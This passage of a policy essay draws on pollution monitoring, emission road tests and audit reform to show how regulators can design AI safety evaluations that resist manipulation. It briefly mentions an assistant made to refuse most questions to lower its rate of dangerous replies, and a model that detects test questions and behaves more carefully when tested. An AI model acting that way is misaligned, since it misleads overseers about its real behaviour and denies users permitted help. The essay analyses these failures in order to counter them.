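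Yang (2026), a conference discussant of the paper, doubts that the satellite comparison proves tampering. The satellite data have a resolution of 10 kilometers, so if a city moved polluters a few kilometers away from a station, the station would record cleaner air but the satellite data would not change. A city may also hire the firm that already runs its stations for convenience. Collusion happened in at least one city, Linfen, where authorities detained 16 people in 2018, including staff of the outside operator, over tampering that had lowered readings by 30% to 50%. Even so, Yang points out that a real contract costs a city more than altering a number. In Perez-Richet and Skreta's terms, the reform raised the cost of falsification, which helps the overseer even if some falsification continues.

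A monitor in a fixed place can also leave nearby areas unprotected. China's water stations detect only pollution released upstream, and He, Wang and Zhang found that this led local officials to regulate polluters just upstream of a station more tightly while neglecting those downstream. Moving the stations or adding more at random places might correct this, but accurate, continuous readings from the same places won't.

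### Testing cars on European roads

The European Union responded to the gap between laboratory and road emissions by adding a road test. Since September 2017, new car models have had to carry portable instruments on a drive that includes city streets, country roads and motorways. Software that recognizes a laboratory test doesn't help a car pass the road test, where the route and traffic vary.

The EU at first allowed diesel cars to emit 168 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometer on the road, 2.1 times the laboratory limit of 80. It later cut the multiple to 1.43, or about 114 milligrams. Part of this allowance was for measurement error, since portable instruments are less exact than laboratory ones. A somewhat less precise test can still be much more informative if it covers the conditions that matter.

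Roadside sensors in several European cities have since recorded much lower nitrogen oxide emissions from diesel cars approved under the road test than from slightly older ones. The test probably caused much of the drop, but manufacturers were also under heavy public pressure after the Volkswagen scandal, and there was no comparison group. The test also applies only within certain ranges of temperature, altitude and driving style, so a car can comply and still pollute heavily on a very cold morning.

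### Repairing the sample, the formula and the report

If an overseer draws the cases at random, the correlation in Meng's identity stays close to zero, so a developer can't lower the reading by supplying easy questions. Random rechecks were among the changes that led auditors in Gujarat to report more honestly. But random sampling needs a complete list of cases, which gives a developer a reason to leave some off.

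Suppose an auditor draws 400 replies from the assistant's log, the developer can't produce 20 of them, and 8 of the other 380 are dangerous. If she leaves out the missing replies, the rate is 2.1% and the assistant passes under the 2.5% ceiling. If she counts all 20 as dangerous, the rate is 7% and it fails. The American Acid Rain Program uses a less drastic method, filling gaps with a recent high value. If the assistant's worst recent month had a rate of 5%, she would count the 20 missing replies as one dangerous reply, and the assistant would pass at 9 in 400, or 2.25%. She needs to choose the method before she sees the gaps, and to allow for gaps with legitimate causes, such as users deleting conversations.

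Mu and colleagues also assess whether estimates based on geography or satellite data could deter officials from switching off American air monitors. If an overseer can estimate the missing readings well, officials gain nothing by hiding them. Missing conversations are harder to estimate because the replies around them may be unrelated to what went wrong.

Pairing indicators makes a check harder to game. A developer can bring the rate of dangerous replies close to zero by making the assistant refuse most questions, so the rule could also limit how often the assistant refuses questions it should answer. The pair works only if the easy way to improve one indicator makes the other worse. It would not catch a model that detects test questions and answers them more carefully than usual, because that improves both indicators. The rule also has to keep the two limits separate, because in a combined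 score a low rate of wrongful refusals could offset a high rate of dangerous replies.

Gasser and colleagues recommend this on a larger scale, with several measures that constrain one another. For hiring software, they suggest accuracy, equal selection rates and stability across different groups of applicants. They don't offer evidence that such sets of measures are harder to game, although the theory of multitask incentives gives some reason to expect it.

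To prevent selective reporting, an overseer can require developers to register their method and number of runs before they start testing. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) found some evidence that registration helps in large American trials of treatments and supplements for heart disease. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials reported a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of 25 after researchers had to register that outcome in advance. Ordinary care and other factors also changed over that period, so registration may not explain the whole drop. Registration is also easier to enforce for a trial with hundreds of patients than for an AI test that a developer can run privately overnight. An overseer can make private practice runs less useful by using new questions in the official test.

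Registration can't show whether a test measures the right thing. To check that, an overseer needs evidence that doesn't come from the developer, such as calls to poison centers or a second source of the assistant's replies. The satellite data in China were useful because local officials couldn't alter them, though they were too coarse to establish what had happened near each station. An independent source also has to be accurate enough to detect the kind of gap the overseer is worried about.

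### What AI rules ask of a measurement

Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to evaluations with internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means the result is correct for the test setting and doesn't come from a flaw in the method. A developer that used only routine questions, or tested a version it didn't plan to release, would have trouble showing external validity.

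The code also calls for independent outside evaluators in many cases. But developers still do much of the testing and make the first judgment of whether that testing is valid. External validity is the hardest of the three requirements to demonstrate before release, when nobody has yet seen how people use the model.

Monitoring after release could fill that gap, but the methods are immature. *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on three workshops and a literature review by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Workshop participants repeatedly asked for guidance on field studies and on monitoring incidents. The report divides monitoring into six categories, including security, compliance and large-scale impacts, and lists unsolved problems in each. According to Gasser and colleagues, the field still lacks validated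 methods and even common terms. The NIST report doesn't offer a method that an overseer could require.

Illinois's SB 315 requires audits. As in Gujarat, their value will depend largely on who chooses and pays the auditors and whether anyone rechecks their work.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, pledged to do the same. An embedded evaluator could see what an ordinary auditor can't, such as abandoned tests, unpublished scores and the number of attempts before a good result. But she would depend on the company for access and work beside its staff every day, and her employer, like the firms running China's monitors, might hope for other business.

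The closest example so far is METR's study of Anthropic's internal data. It began in August, before the pledge, so it isn't clear that the pledge led to it. Companies can remove evidence from embedded evaluators' reports, as Anthropic did from METR's, unless the evaluators' agreements settle in advance what they may publish.

### The costs of a stricter check

Companies can fairly expect to know what a rule requires before they face a penalty for breaking it. A regulator can mostly meet that expectation by publishing the topics, the scoring method and the ceiling while keeping the questions secret. But outsiders can't check secret questions for mistakes, and a developer that fails can't tell whether it deserved to. Releasing the questions after each round solves this, but it means writing new ones every time.

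Conservative rules also fail more systems that deserve to pass. On a random test of 400 questions, an honest assistant with a true rate of 2% fails a 2.5% ceiling about 18% of the time. With the stricter 1.5% ceiling from the earlier example, it fails about 69% of the time. Giving every version of a video the highest score in its class also makes harmless feeds more likely to fail. These errors can also hurt people, for example if a safe medical assistant stays off the market and people use something worse instead.

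Better measurement can be expensive. China expected to spend more than 2 billion yuan on its automatic network, although most of that was for instruments to measure additional pollutants. The government hired private firms partly because it lacked the technical staff to run nearly 1,500 stations itself. It could have barred those firms from taking contracts in the cities they monitored. Fisman and colleagues speculate that it didn't because fewer firms would then have wanted the work. An AI regulator may also struggle to find independent testers, since many of the people who know how to test advanced models work for developers or hope to sell them services.

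Overseers also have reasons to abandon a good testing policy. In Cetemen and Dilmé's model, an overseer who can commit to a policy in advance keeps testing at a constant rate even when she is almost certain the candidate is good. Without that commitment, she would rather stop testing and approve the candidate. A real regulator with a limited budget will be similarly tempted to stop after several years of clean results. A law that fixes a minimum rate of random tests could keep the regulator testing.

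### Whether every metric should expire

Gasser and colleagues think even a well-designed check will stop working, because all metrics decay once people and models optimize against them. AI speeds this up, they argue, because benchmark results feed directly into training. They want every major evaluation framework to carry a sunset clause, so that it lapses unless someone shows it still works. They also propose a body whose main job is to evaluate the evaluations. It would watch for warning signs, such as scores that suddenly reach the maximum or rise without improvement in real outcomes.

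Much of the work on AI tests assumes that better measurement can keep pace with models. METR added longer tasks when its old ones became too easy for models, and Bean and colleagues recommend clearer definitions and better statistics. Gasser and colleagues agree that such improvements are necessary, but argue that each one helps only temporarily.

The evidence from outside AI doesn't support such a general claim about decay. China's PM10 readings became much more informative with the same instruments because the central government changed who handled the data. Later tampering may have undone some of that gain, but studies that Yang cites found that automatic monitoring also led to real reductions in pollution, though some were mainly near the stations. In Frankel and Kartik's model, a manipulated score loses some information and then settles at a level where it is still useful. How fast a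 metric decays probably depends on what it measures. A fixed set of published questions can become worthless as soon as a model trains on it, but nitrogen oxide emissions measured on an unpredictable route are much harder to improve without cleaner exhaust.

Gasser and colleagues' case for expiry dates is stronger for AI benchmarks, where questions often leak and scores often saturate quickly. But their essay doesn't estimate how long a benchmark stays useful, so it gives no basis for choosing the date. If the date is too late, the overseer relies for years on a metric that no longer works. Setting it too early prevents her from comparing this year's models with last year's and gives developers frequent chances to lobby for an easier test.

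Expiry dates also conflict with the value of commitment. Frankel and Kartik's overseer does better when developers believe she won't change the rule, while Gasser and colleagues want her to keep questioning it. She can partly reconcile the two by fixing in advance how and when the rule may change. Gasser and colleagues cite US Food and Drug Administration guidance on medical devices that use AI, which calls for an advance plan of how the device may change and how each change will be validated. A regulator could do the same with her own test. She could keep it fixed until a stated date, then run the old and new versions together for a year and publish both results, so that anyone could see whether the new test was easier to pass.
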